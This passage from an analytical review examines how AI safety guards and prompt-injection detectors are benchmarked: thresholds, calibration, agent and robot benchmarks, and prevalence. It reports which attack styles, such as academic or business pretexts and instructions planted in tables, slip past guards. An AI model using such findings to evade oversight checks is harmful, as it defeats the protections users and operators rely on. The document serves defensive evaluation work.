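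The appendix supports their point. On test prompts from the same nine sources as the training data, LightGBM, a classifier that works mainly from word statistics, had an F1 of 0.968, and a small Gemma model trained on the same training data had 0.974. A ready-made Granite Guardian had 0.757. Llama Guard 3 1B had zero, which would put it last in a plain ranking. Majhi and colleagues attribute that score to a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure, because many of the prompts try to change a chatbot's behaviour without asking for anything harmful, and Llama Guard has no category for that.

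However, equal training shows which design learns most from a given set of examples, while most companies choosing a guard want to know which finished product works best, including whatever data went into it. Training on the test's own sources can also make a classifier look better than it is. When Majhi and colleagues trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on the other five, it caught only 26% of the attacks. The ready-made Granite Guardian had an F1 of 0.901 on that test, which means it caught at least 82% of them.

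The second test can also mislead, because 97% of its prompts are attacks. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984 by flagging every prompt, including all 100 harmless ones.

Strictly equal training is also hard to achieve. Mamba-130M, one of the neural models in the main comparison, had extra training on hate speech, toxicity, personal data and disguised jailbreaks. This probably helped it on the test of disguised prompts, where it scored 0.927 and Gemma scored 0.687. Majhi and colleagues also tuned LightGBM's threshold to give the highest F1 on held-out data, which isn't possible for a guard that outputs only yes or no.

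### Comparing guards at more than one threshold

Defenders of isolated tests can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that an evaluator can publish the settings, show results at several operating points, and let readers judge.

Publishing the settings takes almost no effort. Readers can notice that Artificial Analysis's three policies differ only because it printed its prompts in full. Red Hat, a software company, describes a testing tool whose configuration file specifies which labels in each dataset mean "block" and which mean "pass". One dataset labels prompts as "jailbreak" or "benign", and the file specifies that every jailbreak should be blocked. A reader can therefore see that a guard built to find harmful content will lose marks on that dataset.

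Evaluators usually account for different operating points with an ROC curve. They move the threshold across the full range of a guard's numerical scores and plot recall against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. This area doesn't depend on any single threshold, so evaluators can use it to compare how well a cautious guard and a lenient one separate unsafe text from safe text. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* reports this area, along with precision at fixed levels of recall.

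Harsh and colleagues give an area under the ROC curve for each guard, but for 13 of the 14 the figure equals the average of recall and specificity to within rounding. Calculating the area from yes-or-no labels instead of scores gives this result. Their figures therefore describe one operating point per guard, and readers can't use them to tell whether gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard would do better with a lower threshold.

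*Poly-Guard* reports no threshold-free measure, for two reasons. Many hosted products, including Azure's and Amazon's, don't give the customer a score, and there is no clear evidence that the scores an evaluator can derive from downloadable models are well-calibrated probabilities. Only the missing scores are a real obstacle. A curve drawn across all thresholds depends only on the order in which the guard ranks the texts, so it doesn't require calibrated scores.

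Calibration does matter to an evaluator who wants to set the same threshold for every guard. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine guards on 12 datasets. A guard that writes its verdict as a word has an internal score for each possible word, and these convert to a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s),

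where u and s are the scores for "unsafe" and "safe". If the guard is well calibrated, verdicts that it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

The guards were mostly overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%. A single guard's error also varied widely between datasets, from 9.0% to 68.1% for the first Llama Guard. A threshold of 0.9 can therefore mean quite different things for two guards, or for one guard on two datasets.

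Setting thresholds so that each classifier flags the same share of ordinary prompts is safer than giving every classifier the same threshold value. Karne did this in the experiment described earlier, setting every monitor to flag 1% of the same ordinary prompts before comparing recall. Publishing recall at false positive rates of, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5% would be more useful to most customers than publishing the area under the whole curve, because much of the curve covers thresholds that no product could use.

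### Where two policies draw the line

These measures can remove the need to choose a threshold and, for guards that supply scores, much of the need to map labels. If "controversial" were treated as a middle step on a scale, Qwen Guard would have two points on its curve, and evaluators would not have to choose between a mapping that ranks it first and one that ranks it tenth.

A curve across thresholds still depends on the dataset's definition of harm, and changing the threshold won't add a category that a guard's policy leaves out. An evaluator could score only the categories that all the guards cover. This would remove the worst mismatches, such as testing a politeness model on threats, but the ranking would then apply only to those categories.

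Inan and colleagues point out that policies with identical categories can still differ in what they allow. For example, two classifiers may both cover sexual content, but one flags any explicit scene and the other flags only exploitation. The dataset's label for an explicit scene between adults will match only one of these policies.

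## Whether classifier scores predict how the guarded system behaves

If an evaluator gives every guard the right template, a matching policy and a comparable threshold, the guard with the highest recall finds the most unsafe text in that test set. A developer also wants to know which guard will let the fewest harmful answers reach users. That depends on which unsafe prompts a guard misses as well as how many.

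### Which prompts the guard misses

If an input guard either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, a harmful answer requires the guard to pass the prompt and the target model to comply. For unsafe prompts,

P(harm) = P(guard passes) × P(target complies, given that the guard passes).

The first factor is the guard's miss rate, which an isolated test measures. The second, how often the target model complies with prompts that get past the guard, is harder to measure. A no-guard baseline gives the compliance rate across all the prompts, including those the guard would have blocked.

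Take an invented set of 1,000 harmful prompts, 200 of which the target model would answer without a guard.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts missed | 100 | 300 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Missed prompts that the target model answers | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful answers, as a share of all prompts | 8% | 2% |
| Estimate from miss rate × 20% | 2% | 6% |

Guard A has much better recall, but the system that uses it gives four times as many harmful answers. The last row is the estimate a developer would get by multiplying the isolated miss rate by the baseline. The estimate assumes that the guard's misses are independent of the target model's behaviour, and here it ranks the guards in the wrong order.

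Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for two safeguards that read the same input, and it works equally well for a guard and a target model:

P(harm) = mc + ρ√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c)),

where m is the guard's miss rate, c is the share of prompts that the unguarded target model answers, and ρ is the correlation between a miss and an answer. The estimate in the table is the first term, mc. For guard A, ρ is 0.5, because it tends to miss the prompts that the target model answers. For guard B, it is about −0.2.

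Earlier results from Karne and from Wang and colleagues show how large this error is with real models. For each guard, the table below shows the overall miss rate multiplied by the target model's baseline, next to the share of harmful requests that got past both the guard and the model.

| Target model | Guard reading prompts | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | Llama Guard 3 | 45% | 50% |
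| Gemma-4-31B-IT | WildGuard | 24% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | gpt-oss-safeguard | 22% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama Guard | 17% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildGuard | 8% | 14% |
| Vicuna-13B | Llama Guard | 46% | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | WildGuard | 23% | 19% |

Six of the seven estimates are too low, by 2 to 6 percentage points, which fits Karne's finding that guards mostly catch what the target model already refuses. But the estimates rank the guards correctly for every target model, so the reversal in the invented example, though possible, doesn't occur with these guards. A developer who relied on the estimates would have picked the right guard and, in most cases, thought the product safer than it was. The Llama 3 and Vicuna estimates are rougher than the Gemma ones because they are products of averages over nine sets of attacks, and some of those attacks generated new prompts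 for each system.

Karne avoided the assumption by combining the guard's log with the no-guard baseline prompt by prompt. In the invented example, this method correctly ranks guard B above guard A, because B catches 90% of the prompts that the target model would answer and A catches 60%.

### Guards that miss the same things

Developers who install several guards often multiply the guards' miss rates to estimate the combined rate, assuming that a second guard will catch most of what the first one misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the unsafe actions. Multiplying their rates gives 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the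 1.4% expected from multiplication.

A guard's accuracy was a poor guide to how many unsafe actions it caught that the judges had missed. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a request for human review as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of unsafe actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

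This doesn't make text-matching rules a safe second layer in general. The rules missed about 6% of unsafe actions in two of Yang's three collections, including one that the rules' developers had used for tuning, and 52.9% in the third, which covered unfamiliar material. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the rules, and acknowledges that finding no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' doesn't prove the misses are independent.

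Yang's guards all read the same recorded actions, but in a running system, one safeguard may change what the next one reads. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests of six safeguards suggested that attacks would succeed on 47% of harmful requests against all six together, but they succeeded on 57% against the assembled system. As described earlier, separate tests of the full set of seven also underestimated how often the system would refuse safe requests. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the target model's instructions, so some requests that every safeguard allowed on its own failed once the researchers combined the safeguards.

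### Robots in a simulated household

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, published in October 2026, researchers gave a simulated household robot 300 safe chores and 300 unsafe instructions. The unsafe instructions carried risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and the researchers disguised them using five attack methods. A target model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a list of actions, which the simulator carried out.

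Some of the six guards read the instruction, some read the finished plan, and others check each action just before the robot performs it. The researchers tested two of them, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, on both instructions and plans, with and without the robot's camera image, which brings the total for all six guards to twelve configurations.

The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard never intervenes. The harm rate is the share in which the dangerous outcome occurs in the simulator. For some tasks, software checks for that outcome by comparing the final state of the objects with a dangerous state specified in advance, and GPT-4o judges the other tasks.

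The table shows one configuration of each guard with GPT-4o as the target model. The estimate is the bypass rate multiplied by the unguarded harm rate.

| Guard | What it checks | Bypass rate | Estimated harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.74% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.24% | 3.5% | 5.75% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22.08% | 10.5% | 13.41% |
| EMBGuard, text only | Instruction | 33.07% | 15.8% | 19.72% |
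| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Plan | 44.42% | 21.2% | 21.18% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.47% | 38.4% | 35.55% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.05% | 39.2% | 23.85% |

The estimate is within 4 points of the actual harm rate for 11 of the 12 configurations, and within 6 points for the same 11 with DeepSeek. This is good evidence that a guard's misses can predict harm, at least when the evaluator measures them on the same attacks that the system will face. When text-only Llama Guard read instructions, it let through 67.22% of the prompts from one attack with either target model, so testing the guard alone on those prompts should have given the same number.

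RoboGuard is the exception, with an estimate about 15 points too high for both target models. It let through almost twice as many attacks as text-only Llama Guard did when reading plans, yet the harm rates with the two guards differed by less than 3 points. The researchers credit RoboGuard's rule of sending the plan back to the target model for revision after a violation, instead of ending the run.

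The published figures also suggest that RoboGuard intervened more often than its bypass rate implies. If it had left 82.05% of the runs alone, it could have prevented harm only in the other 17.95%, and the harm rate would have stayed near 30%. Instead, the harm rate fell to 23.85%, and there is a similar gap with DeepSeek. Some runs counted as bypasses therefore probably included a revised plan. A classifier-only benchmark that treated those runs as misses would greatly underrate RoboGuard.

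Harm can also follow a flag. Under one attack, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a harm rate of 4.35%, which are the percentages that 12 bypasses and 13 harmful outcomes in 299 runs would give. At least one harmful outcome must have happened after RoboSafe intervened. The formula for such a guard needs a second term:

P(harm) = P(pass) × P(harm, given a pass) + P(flag) × P(harm, given a flag).

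The second term is zero if every flag ends the run before anything dangerous happens. A guard that checks actions one at a time may flag the third action after the first two have done damage. A plan revised after a flag may also be dangerous.

### Blocked chores

RoboSafe had the lowest harm rate, but it intervened in 91% of the safe chores. With RoboSafe, the robot completed only 11.33% of them, compared with 64.77% without a guard, so few people would want to use it.

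For guards that only block, the false positive rate predicted this loss fairly well. Text-only Llama Guard wrongly stopped 21.67% of safe chores when it read plans. If those chores were as difficult as the rest, the robot should have completed about 51%, and it completed 53%. Adding the camera image cut the false positive rate to 11.71% and raised completion to 57.86%, but the harm rate rose from 21.18% to 34.11%. The image seems to have made the guard block less often without making it more accurate.

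*CT0* (2026), a paper describing a cybersecurity model, gives a smaller example from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email while attackers try to misdirect them through outside content. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but the number of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 23 to 13 of 32. With a second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. If the guards were compared only on attack success, the first would look almost as good as the second.

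Recall measured in isolation predicted harm less well in *RedVLA* (2026), which tests robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements. In recorded runs, a guard caught 73.4% of the dangerous runs on tasks it had trained on and 69.1% on new tasks. When the guard ran live, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time on the familiar tasks and 46.7% on the new ones. Multiplying the guard's miss rates by the attack success rates without the guard (90.9% and 98.3%) would have predicted 24% and 30%. From familiar to new tasks, recall fell by about 4 points while attack success rose by about 15 points.

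The thresholds may explain part of this. The researchers measured recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%, but set the live guard's threshold by a separate method. A live guard also has to raise the alarm before the robot does something dangerous, while a guard tested on recordings is scored as correct even if its label would have come too late.

### Seconds per check and seconds per task

The household benchmark measured both the time each guard took and the length of the whole run, relative to the same robot without a guard. These are the figures for safe chores with GPT-4o:

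| Guard | Guard's own time per chore | Whole run (no guard = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, eight configurations | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s | 2.77 |
| MADRA | 9.72 s | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s | 4.45 |

The guards rank in mostly the same order by check time and by run time, but RoboGuard and MADRA switch ranks. RoboGuard's checks take less time than MADRA's, but its runs take slightly longer, probably because the target model has to plan again each time RoboGuard rejects a plan.

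When text-only EMBGuard read instructions, the ratio was 0.96, so the average run was 4% shorter with the guard than without it. An extra check can't make the target model plan faster, but the average includes runs in which the guard wrongly blocked a safe chore before the robot had planned or done anything.

Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds on each of 100 safe chores. A guard adds half a second to every chore and wrongly blocks 10 of them as soon as it has read the instruction. The average run falls to 18.5 seconds, so the guarded robot looks 7.5% faster, although it takes longer on each of the 90 chores it finishes. Dividing the total time by the number of finished chores gives 20.6 seconds, which is a fairer figure. In the DeepSeek results, the configuration with the shortest runs, at 0.91, wrongly stopped 18.39% of the safe chores.

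How much time a block saves depends on when the guard checks the run. When Llama Guard blocked an attack after reading only the instruction, the run took 2–6% of its normal time. When it read the plan instead, a blocked run took 30–88%, because the target model had already done the planning. This is a real saving for attacks, since the developer wants those runs to end early. But a false alarm on a safe chore also shortens the run, so false alarms improve the guard's measured time.

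The time per check can also understate the difference between two guards. *StepGuard* reports that its 4-billion-parameter guard for agents, StepGuard, took 0.60 seconds per check on AgentDojo, while another agent guard, ShieldAgent, took 0.90, about 50% longer. Agents guarded by ShieldAgent needed more checks per task (5.86 versus 4.22), so its checks took 5.25 seconds per task, more than twice StepGuard's 2.53.

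### Small differences in accuracy

StepGuard, which appeared in August 2026, also compares two versions of its guard that differ only in the last stage of training. One version used a standard method. The other gave extra weight to whichever kind of example, safe or unsafe, the guard was labelling less accurately at the time. The paper tests both versions on recorded material and live, in AgentDojo and in AgentDyn, a similar environment with longer and less predictable tasks.

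| | Standard training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded material | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Safe examples labelled correctly | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Unsafe examples labelled correctly | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentDyn: attack success rate | 9.0% | 9.3% |

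The two versions differed by 0.7 points in accuracy but by 5.4 and 6.7 points in completed tasks. Anyone choosing by accuracy would reasonably have considered them equal.

The balanced version raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe examples, and these changes largely cancelled out in overall accuracy. With this version, the agent completed more tasks, and slightly more attacks succeeded. An isolated test would have shown the direction of both effects if it had reported the two error rates separately.

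The classifier's score wouldn't have shown the size of the effect on the agent. The balanced version wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe recorded examples. If it did that on every one of the 4.22 checks in an average AgentDojo task, and the errors were independent, only about 36% of safe tasks would finish without a false alarm. The agent actually completed 90.7%. Ordinary tool calls are probably much easier to label than the recorded examples, many of which put a safe action in a suspicious context. Also, when the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it and tells the agent to reconsider, so the agent can still finish the task another way.

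The 6.7-point difference may also be only four tasks, since the published AgentDyn completion rates all match what a set of 60 tasks would give. The researchers ran the final version three times on the same trained model but didn't retrain it from scratch, so another training run might give a larger or smaller gap.

### Rankings of four guards

The appendix to *StepGuard* reports live results for three other guards. TS-Guard and ShieldAgent were designed for agents, while Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard. Besides AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the tests included AgentHarm, which gives agents openly malicious tasks and scores how far they get.

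| Guard | Accuracy, AgentDojo actions | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Accuracy, AgentHarm actions | Malicious score, AgentHarm | Safe tasks completed, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | 21.2% | – | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 1.2% | 9.3% | 73.8% | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 76.2% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 12.3% | 15.7% | 72.1% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
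| ShieldAgent | 65.2% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 18.7% |

Isolated accuracy on actions taken from AgentDojo ranks the four guards in the same order as their live attack success rates on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The match on AgentDojo is less surprising because the isolated test uses material from that environment. The match on AgentDyn suggests that the scores carry over to a different environment with the same general kind of attack.

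On AgentHarm, a more accurate classifier did not always make the guarded agent less harmful. ShieldAgent was the least accurate of the four classifiers, but the agent it guarded did the least harm. That agent also completed only 18.7% of the safe tasks, because ShieldAgent flags so much that it stops most legitimate work along with most malicious work. Its low accuracy reflects these false alarms.

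In a separate breakdown of errors, ShieldAgent labelled 96.4% of unsafe examples correctly, compared with 74.7% for TS-Guard and 22.2% for Qwen3-4B. Yet it allowed more successful AgentDojo attacks than either of them. Choosing the guard with the highest recall in that breakdown would have meant choosing the worst of the four for AgentDojo. The researchers don't explain this result. The breakdown may use a different mix of examples, or the agent may have found another way to carry out an attack after a flag.

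Accuracy ranked the guards correctly there partly because of which ones the researchers deployed. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard only on recorded material, where it had an accuracy of 71.1% on the AgentDojo actions and an F1 of zero. It caught none of the unsafe actions, so its accuracy came entirely from labeling safe ones correctly. It would rank above ShieldAgent by accuracy but last by F1. If it also caught nothing in live use, attacks would have succeeded about as often as with no guard.

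The most accurate guard also did not have the highest completion rate on safe tasks. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 93.0% of safe tasks with Qwen3-4B, 92.8% with TS-Guard and 90.7% with StepGuard. The unguarded agent completed 89.7%, so the differences between the three guards may be mostly noise. On AgentDyn, StepGuard had the lowest completion rate of the four setups.

### The same leaderboard with two target models

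The household benchmark appears to provide much stronger evidence that results carry over. The researchers combined five measures into one score for each configuration, and the twelve configurations ranked in exactly the same order with GPT-4o as with DeepSeek-V3.2. Such a match would be almost impossible by chance.

But eight of the twelve configurations are versions of Llama Guard or EMBGuard, so there are fewer than twelve separate guards. The two target models also behave much alike in this test. Without a guard, the robot caused harm in 47.74% of unsafe runs with GPT-4o and 41.91% with DeepSeek, and it completed 64.77% of safe chores with GPT-4o and 61.87% with DeepSeek. Agreement between them is weak evidence about a target model that refuses most dangerous instructions by itself.

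The combined score also hides some disagreement between the rankings for the two target models. By harm rate alone, MADRA ranked second-lowest with GPT-4o (13.41%) but eighth-lowest with DeepSeek (24.60%). No other configuration moved more than two places. MADRA has several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe, and the researchers suggest that it is more sensitive to differences in how the attacks word the instruction for each target model. That can't be the whole explanation, because MADRA's bypass rate also rose from about 30% to 61% on an attack that only adds a fixed story to the instruction, while text-only Llama Guard's stayed at 38% when given the same kind of instruction.

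MADRA kept its place on the leaderboard partly because the score measures speed relative to other configurations. The researchers rescaled delay so that the quickest configuration gets 1 and the slowest gets 0. When the target model changed, MADRA's runs went from 2.67 to 4.70 times the length of the unguarded robot's, while RoboSafe's went from 4.45 to 20.40 times. If the researchers rescaled each target model's results separately, MADRA's speed score rose from 0.51 to 0.81, which made up for most of what it lost on security.

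The score is an equal average of the bypass rate, the harm rate, the false positive rate, task completion and speed, each converted so that higher is better. AgentSpec scores about 0.68 and RoboSafe about 0.41, although the harm rate with AgentSpec was six times as high. That order may be right for someone who mainly wants a robot to complete household tasks, but someone more concerned about harm might weight the five measures differently. Comparing harm and completed tasks separately would better test whether rankings carry over.

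## Whether benchmark inputs match what a deployed guard receives

Whether a benchmark tests a classifier alone or a whole system doesn't determine how realistic its inputs are. ToxicChat is usually used to test classifiers alone, but real people typed its prompts into a public chatbot. The household-robot benchmark tested a whole guarded system, but its unsafe instructions came from researchers, who had disguised them.

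### The share of unsafe inputs

Most test sets contain far more unsafe text than an ordinary product receives. For a guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that difference alone changes several of the usual scores:

| Share of inputs that are unsafe | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| 7% | 57.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 95.0% |

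At the lowest prevalence, a product with 100,000 messages a day receives 100 unsafe ones. The guard catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 safe messages. Accuracy is misleading here, since a guard that flagged nothing would score 99.9% on the same traffic.

The 50% row is close to XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and to the Domyn benchmark, where 54.7% of texts are. The 7% row matches ToxicChat. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled the first messages that people sent to a demo of the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023, and 7.1% of the 10,166 messages they kept were toxic. This rate comes from a real service, though they warn that users of larger services such as ChatGPT may differ.

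Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, because each is calculated within the unsafe texts or within the safe ones. Nor does the area under the ROC curve. Precision, F1, accuracy, the Matthews correlation and the share of inputs flagged all do. A developer who knows a guard's recall and false positive rate can recalculate its precision for any prevalence p:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

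This works only if the product's safe and unsafe texts resemble those in the test. A false positive rate measured on XSTest's safe prompts, which are deliberately alarming, probably overstates the rate for ordinary chat. Anthropic's final classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic. With a false positive rate that low, the guard in the bottom row would have a precision of about 64% instead of 2%. When unsafe messages are rare, the false positive rate on ordinary text matters more than almost any other figure a benchmark could report.

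The prevalence behind a published score isn't always clear. Lin and colleagues report that they scored detectors only on the messages that people had labelled, after a filter had set aside thousands that looked harmless. About 13% of the labelled messages should be toxic. But they report 77.3% recall and 6.3% precision for one detector, HateBERT, which is impossible at that prevalence because its precision would have been about 10% even if it had flagged every safe message. That score, at least, probably covers the full test set, including the messages the filter set aside.

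### What people type into chatbots

Arithmetic can correct for a benchmark's prevalence but not for the wrong kind of text. When Lin and colleagues ran existing detectors on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. Developers had built most detectors for social media, where people post their views. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can be politely worded.

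To check whether the training text was responsible, the researchers trained the same small model on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat's own training half had an F1 of 72.1%. Training on RealToxicityPrompts, the main source of the Domyn benchmark, gave 47.7%, and training on six older datasets combined gave 42.7%. The ToxicChat version had an advantage because the same people had labelled its training and test data, and the detectors are three years old. Still, a guard's score on web text is weak evidence of how it will handle chat.

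Larger logs of real conversations could supply a better estimate of prevalence, but most of them have not been labelled by hand. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages in the ShareChat collection, 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat. A second detector gave substantially different results on the ShareChat collection.

A flagged share isn't a prevalence. If the detector's error rates are known, the conversion is

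p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

An estimate of the share of unsafe messages is most sensitive to errors in the guard's false positive rate when unsafe messages are rare. If a guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6% of messages, about 1.2% of messages are unsafe. If its false positive rate on that traffic is actually 4%, the unsafe share is 2.3%, almost twice as much.

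### Qwen3Guard on new prompts

Another weakness of public test sets is that a guard's makers may have trained it on them or on similar text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

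The new set has 145 prompts, of which 135 are unsafe and ten are safe, and 75 of the 145 present the request as academic research or company business. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points. The public part contains roughly 800 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, though the paper's table of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than its stated total. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most of the safe prompts right. Because the new set has so few of them, the guard's accuracy will be lower there even if its recall stays the same.

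Recall can be estimated from the published figures, but only as a range, because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten safe prompts each guard labelled correctly.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

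Qwen3Guard missed far more of the new prompts. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the change in the share of harmful prompts. Young lists both models as failing to generalise.

The paper suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into training data (contamination), but acknowledges that it can't prove this and that the new prompts may simply differ in style or content. A difference in style or content fits some of the results better. On the prompts with a business pretext, the ten guards together were wrong 96.8% of the time, and the best guard caught a quarter of the prompts. Contamination could explain why one guard did well on the public sets, but it wouldn't make the other nine fail on the new one.

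Some of the new prompts are also hard to call unsafe. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). A security trainer might ask this. The new set's labellers agreed closely with each other, but a guard with a narrower policy could reasonably allow the question.

A better test for contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty. If Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 90% to 35% on those, contamination would be the most likely explanation. The current result is good evidence that an 85.3% score doesn't carry over to indirect requests of this kind. It doesn't estimate performance on real attacks, because the new prompts were written for the study rather than collected from users and, according to the paper, may be biased towards styles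 expected to succeed.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. By that measure, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B is the best of the ten, with a drop of 6.5 points. But it was only about as accurate as random guessing on both sets of prompts. Overall, it caught only half of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones.

### Adding Wikipedia to the prompt

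Many products search a collection of documents and insert relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guard in such a product may have to judge a short question surrounded by several pages of other text, a kind of input that few test sets include.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured the effect of retrieved passages without running a live product. They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks, added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each, and compared each guard's labels with and without the passages. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two gpt-oss models instructed to act as classifiers. For output guards, they collected 54,179 answers from eight language models and kept each answer the same while adding or removing the passages. Any change in a label therefore came from the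 added text.

| | Input guards | Output guards |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The last output figure comes from 150 changed labels that the researchers checked by hand. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard. It changed 24% of its labels, about nine in ten of them for the worse, which implies that its recall fell by about 19 percentage points. But it was the most stable output guard of the three Llama Guards. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable input guard of the five and the least stable output guard, so testing it in one position wouldn't have predicted its result in the other.

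A single passage caused much of the effect, and using ten usually added little. Randomly chosen passages also changed labels, so the effect isn't only due to relevant articles making harmful questions look scholarly.

The researchers then tried 1,569 safe questions from XSTest and OR-Bench. Input guards changed their labels for about 14% of these questions, but only a third of the changes were for the worse, and the false positive rate fell overall. Harmless text seems to push guards towards "safe" regardless of the question, which causes more misses and fewer false alarms. This resembles a change of operating point. If the guard supplies a score, a developer could lower the threshold to compensate, then measure whether the guard still separates safe from unsafe questions as well as before. The researchers didn't run that comparison.

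The study tested two simple remedies. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more time to reason cut its rate of changed labels by about 0.5 points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. Telling guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by showing the input guard only the user's question, but then the guard can't catch a harmful instruction hidden in a document. The developer has to decide what the guard will receive in the product, and the benchmark should then give it the same input.

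### Emails, tables and tool calls

Agents need guards that can find such hidden instructions, which Mozilla.ai sees as a reason to test components as well as whole systems. An agent may have access to private data, take requests in ordinary language and read untrusted material from outside, and each connection gives an attacker another way in. The company points out in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that most guards were trained on a system's inputs and outputs, not on the data that moves around inside it.

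Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors on instructions planted in emails and tables. The attacks came from the BIPIA benchmark, which has no harmless examples, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset. It used the same prompts alongside 11,250 email attacks and 22,550 table attacks, so attacks made up 50% of the email test and 67% of the table test. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

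| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, emails | Recall, tables | F1, emails | F1, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | About 56% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 87% |
| PIGuard | About 26% | 96% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Sentinel | About 6% | 82% | 2% | 87% | 3% |
| Harm Guard | About 1% | 46% | 9% | 63% | 17% |

Deepset's F1 rose by nine points between the tests only because the number of attacks doubled; its error rates stayed the same. Sentinel's performance did get worse, with recall falling from 82% to 2% when the planted instructions moved from emails to tables. A developer who tested only on emails would have ranked Sentinel best of the ten classifiers.

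Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective and let enough harmless prompts through. The first claim is well supported for these attacks, but the second is doubtful because PIGuard wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of chat prompts in which many harmless requests are deliberately worded like jailbreaks. Since they weren't a sample of emails or tables, the test can't show how often PIGuard would flag a normal invoice. A fairer test would plant instructions in half of a set of real emails and leave the other half unchanged.

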